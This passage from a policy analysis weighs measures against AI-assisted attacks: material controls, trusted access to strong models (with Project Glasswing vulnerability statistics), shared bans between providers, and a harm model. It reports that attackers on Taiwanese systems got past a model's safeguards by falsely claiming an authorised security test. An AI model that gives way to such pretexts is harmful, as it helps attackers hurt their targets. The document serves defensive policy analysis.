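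There is little direct evidence of how many attacks these controls prevent. Aum Shinrikyo's failed attempts to make biological weapons suggest that the practical steps are a serious obstacle, but neither the Forecasting Research Institute's survey nor the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues isolates the effect of controls on materials.

Physical controls also need wide coverage, because an attacker may find a supplier that doesn't screen or a country without rules. They are less effective against a state-backed team with its own laboratories, and they do nothing about ordinary cyberattacks. They may also increase *d*, the share of attackers who change weapons. Someone who can't obtain DNA might buy the ingredients for a bomb instead, which is a reason to regulate explosives precursors too.

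A RAND report recommends combining several kinds of control. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes the report's nine measures, which include restricting access to materials, detecting early signs of misuse and limiting the most dangerous biological data to legitimate scientists. RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, since an attack that doctors can quickly contain is less appealing to someone who wants mass casualties. However, limits on data could slow useful research, and much biological data is already public.

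### Using the capability lag for defence

Under trusted access, defenders can use a restricted model to find and fix flaws before attackers have a model as good. Attackers can still switch models, but trusted access lowers *e* because a substitute is less useful to them when their targets have fewer flaws. Fixing flaws can reduce the harm from jailbreaks in the same way. Trusted access also gives approved defenders an alternative to the filters that blocked Hugging Face's investigators.

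Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners in spring 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within a month or so. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the early counts of reported and patched flaws, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them. The counts cover flaws found by all Claude models, including Mythos Preview:

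| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Finding the flaws was evidently much easier than fixing them. By November, security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% of those as real. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

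Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, so the average leaves out the slow cases if it covers only finished patches. By November, seven months after the launch, about seven in eight reported flaws still had no known patch, although many of the reports were probably recent. Seven months is also the upper end of the capability lag that AISI measured in cybersecurity.

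Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck thinks the results are far worse than Anthropic's publicity suggested. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger, less than 1% of everything the models found. But maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them, so the share of reported flaws that have been fixed is a fairer measure. Anthropic's dashboard also shows a higher total than the ledger, 629 patches. Between September and November, the dashboard's total rose by 208, while Garrity counted only 15 new fixes in the ledger. The reason for the difference is unclear.

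His criticism of the quality of the reports has more support. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and the maintainers had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. Checking false reports takes time that volunteers could spend on real flaws.

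Companies that repair their own software seem to do better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Mosk, an economist, compared large US technology firms that had the model with Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules excluded. Relative to the Chinese firms, the US firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they took no longer than before to fix them.

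Mosk also found that the share of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. Suppose a firm discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, or 1.4%. If it later discloses 2,800 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to 0.5%. There was a real risk that publishing more flaws would help attackers, and the finding is good evidence that it didn't. It is weaker evidence that attacks declined. Mosk's data also don't show whether users installed the patches.

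The programme may also have helped companies outside it, an effect that resembles a diffusion of benefits. Independent researchers, who earn money by reporting flaws to software companies, had no access to Mythos. Mosk found that those who had worked only on the selected firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

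Trusted access can fail if an attacker steals or borrows an approved account. Anthropic has reduced this risk for some customers by scanning their code with Mythos 5 and giving them only the results, so they never use the model directly (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). Patches can also help attackers, as Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed. Organisations without access fall behind, which may push attackers towards them.

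### Sharing information about banned users

An attacker banned by one provider can open an account with another that doesn't know about the ban. If providers warn each other about the attackers they ban, switching between hosted models becomes harder, which lowers *s*. The warnings may also lower *j*, the share who get the restricted model to help anyway, if they expose false identities or resellers.

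In a hypothetical example, a banned user tries four other providers, and each has an independent 30% chance of recognising the user before any harm occurs. The user has a 99% chance of getting past at least one provider. If shared warnings raise each provider's chance of recognising the user to 90%, the user's chance of getting past at least one falls to 34%.

The operator that Unit 42 described and the account pools that Google found show that attackers use several providers. A provider that shared the patterns behind such accounts could help other providers find these users' accounts, even if the users had changed their names.

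*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) recommends that governments and companies rapidly share intelligence about AI-driven attacks. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. No public figures show how many banned users such exchanges have stopped, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning.

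Any scheme must include the providers that attackers move to. Lee (2026) argues in the opinion article *Dark models* that attacks using Chinese models are harder to trace because the models' makers don't report criminal use. The United States and China have made progress towards a channel for notifying each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The channel might help with a major attack, but it isn't designed to share information about routine account bans.

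Shared bans don't affect open-weight models that attackers run themselves, and sometimes nobody knows which provider to warn. Lee describes an attack on Taiwanese government systems in July 2026, in which AI agents compromised at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers got past the model's safeguards by claiming to be running an authorised security test. The security company that studied the attack couldn't determine which model they had used.

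Shared bans can also hurt innocent people. Suppose providers have a million users in total, 100 of whom are malicious, and a detection system catches 90% of those 100 but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 90 malicious users and about 1,000 innocent ones. A security researcher flagged by mistake would lose access to every participating service instead of one. Providers could reduce this harm by investigating a warning before banning the user, and by sharing technical patterns instead of names when names aren't needed.

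### How wider coverage changes remaining harm

The formula for remaining harm is *j* + *s* × *e* + *d* × *h*, where 1 is the harm without any restriction. The following comparison uses invented numbers to show what might happen if a restriction that one company had imposed alone spread to all the major developers:

| Term | One company | All major developers | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
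| *g*, share who give up | 0.20 | 0.30 | Some people find no substitute worth using |
| *j*, share who get the restricted model to help | 0.20 | 0.25 | Jailbreaks become more attractive |
| *s*, share who switch models | 0.50 | 0.30 | Fewer good substitutes remain |
| *e*, effectiveness after switching | 0.80 | 0.40 | The best uncovered model is weaker |
| *d*, share who change weapons | 0.10 | 0.15 | Some former switchers try another kind of attack |
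| *h*, relative harm of the new weapon | 0.50 | 0.60 | The newcomers are more capable |
| Remaining harm | 0.65 | 0.46 | |

Wider coverage cuts the harm from switching models by 0.28, from 0.40 to 0.12. Jailbreaks add 0.05 and changes of weapon add 0.04, which offsets about a third of that reduction, so total harm falls by 0.19, or 29%. With the other numbers for wider coverage unchanged, *h* would have to exceed about 1.9 before wider coverage resulted in more harm than the single company's restriction.

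The gain also shrinks as uncovered models improve. If *e* returned to 0.80 and nothing else changed, remaining harm would rise from 0.46 to 0.58. In practice, more people would also switch to the better substitutes, bringing the total closer to the original 0.65.
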